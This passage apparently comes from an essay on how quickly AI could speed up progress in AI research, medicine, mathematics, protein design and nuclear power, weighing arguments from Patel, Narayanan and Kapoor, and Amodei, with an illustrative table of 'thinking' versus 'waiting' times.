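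In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel considers a related criticism from Cindy Wu, who argues that much of AI research consists of turning vague goals into measures that models cannot cheat. Patel answers that AI research already has general measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that methods often work far beyond their original task. Researchers built the transformer for translation, for example, but it is also good at generating images. A study Patel helped to fund found that improvements in data explain more of the progress since 2019 in the first stage of training than model design does. But those improvements came mainly from filtering text and generating it artificially, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

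This reply is stronger against Wu than against Reed. A general method for learning still needs data, and filtering existing text cannot provide data on negotiations or experiments that nobody has written down. If Reed is right, gains in AI research could compound for a while and still produce a system that is far better at AI research than at running a hospital.

### Experiments, money and permission

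The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. Companies can speed up invention by buying chips, but adoption depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change. Hospitals, banks and courts adopt new tools especially slowly, because a mistake there can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that user counts can overstate adoption, because many people may use a product only a little.

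AI's supporters can reply that adoption lags have been getting shorter and that AI can help with the adaptation. New firms built around AI could also replace those that are slow to change, as new factories built around electric motors replaced older ones. But some of the sectors where delays matter most are hard for new firms to enter, because a start-up needs permission to treat patients or run a reactor.

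In medicine, Amodei suggests that better drugs would themselves shorten the delay. Trials are often large and slow because researchers have to detect a small benefit. The number of patients they need falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. The COVID-19 vaccines worked so well that their trials gave a clear result within months. But regulators also need time to look for side effects, and a short trial can't show harms that take five years to appear, however well the drug works.

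Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against predictions about the economy. Beliefs can change sooner than the economy does. If an AI-designed drug cured most patients with a disease in one trial, doctors and investors would change their minds long before the drug reached every hospital.

### Three fields at different speeds

Expectations should therefore change quickly in some fields and slowly in others. The table gives invented but plausible times, in months, for a mathematical proof, a protein that attaches to a chosen target, and a new kind of nuclear power station. "Thinking" is work that AI can speed up, and "waiting" is everything else, including laboratory tests, licences and construction.

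| Project | Thinking | Waiting | Speed-up if thinking is 100 times faster | Speed-up if waiting is also halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 24 | 0.1 | 71 times | 83 times |
| Protein | 6 | 3 | 2.9 times | 5.8 times |
| Power station | 24 | 180 | 1.1 times | 2.3 times |

The reset has largely happened in mathematics, where a single checked proof can change what every specialist believes within days. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt writes that it is hard to imagine the trend continuing for another year, but he expects it to.

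In protein design, each round of tests takes weeks or months, but a laboratory can test hundreds of designs at once. Beliefs about whether a general AI model can design useful proteins could therefore change within a few rounds, or a year or two. A drug based on such a protein would also need trials and approval, so it will take much longer to find out whether AI can cure a disease than whether it can design a protein that binds.

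The power station is slowest because almost all of the time is spent waiting. The company behind Vogtle 3, a reactor in the US state of Georgia, applied for a licence in March 2008, received it in February 2012 and began selling power in July 2023. Faster thinking might have prevented some of the construction delays, so the table slightly understates how much AI could help. But halving the wait would do far more than making the designers a hundred times faster. China often builds reactors in five to seven years, which suggests that much of the American delay comes from regulation, experience and management, and that a country could reduce it with or without AI.

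AI could still change what people think about nuclear power before anyone builds a new station, as the Frisch–Peierls memorandum did for the atomic bomb. A convincing design for a much cheaper reactor would give a government a reason to pay for a prototype. But the memorandum greatly underestimated the bomb's cost, and cost is usually what people doubt about a power station, so investors would have good reason to wait for the first actual costs.
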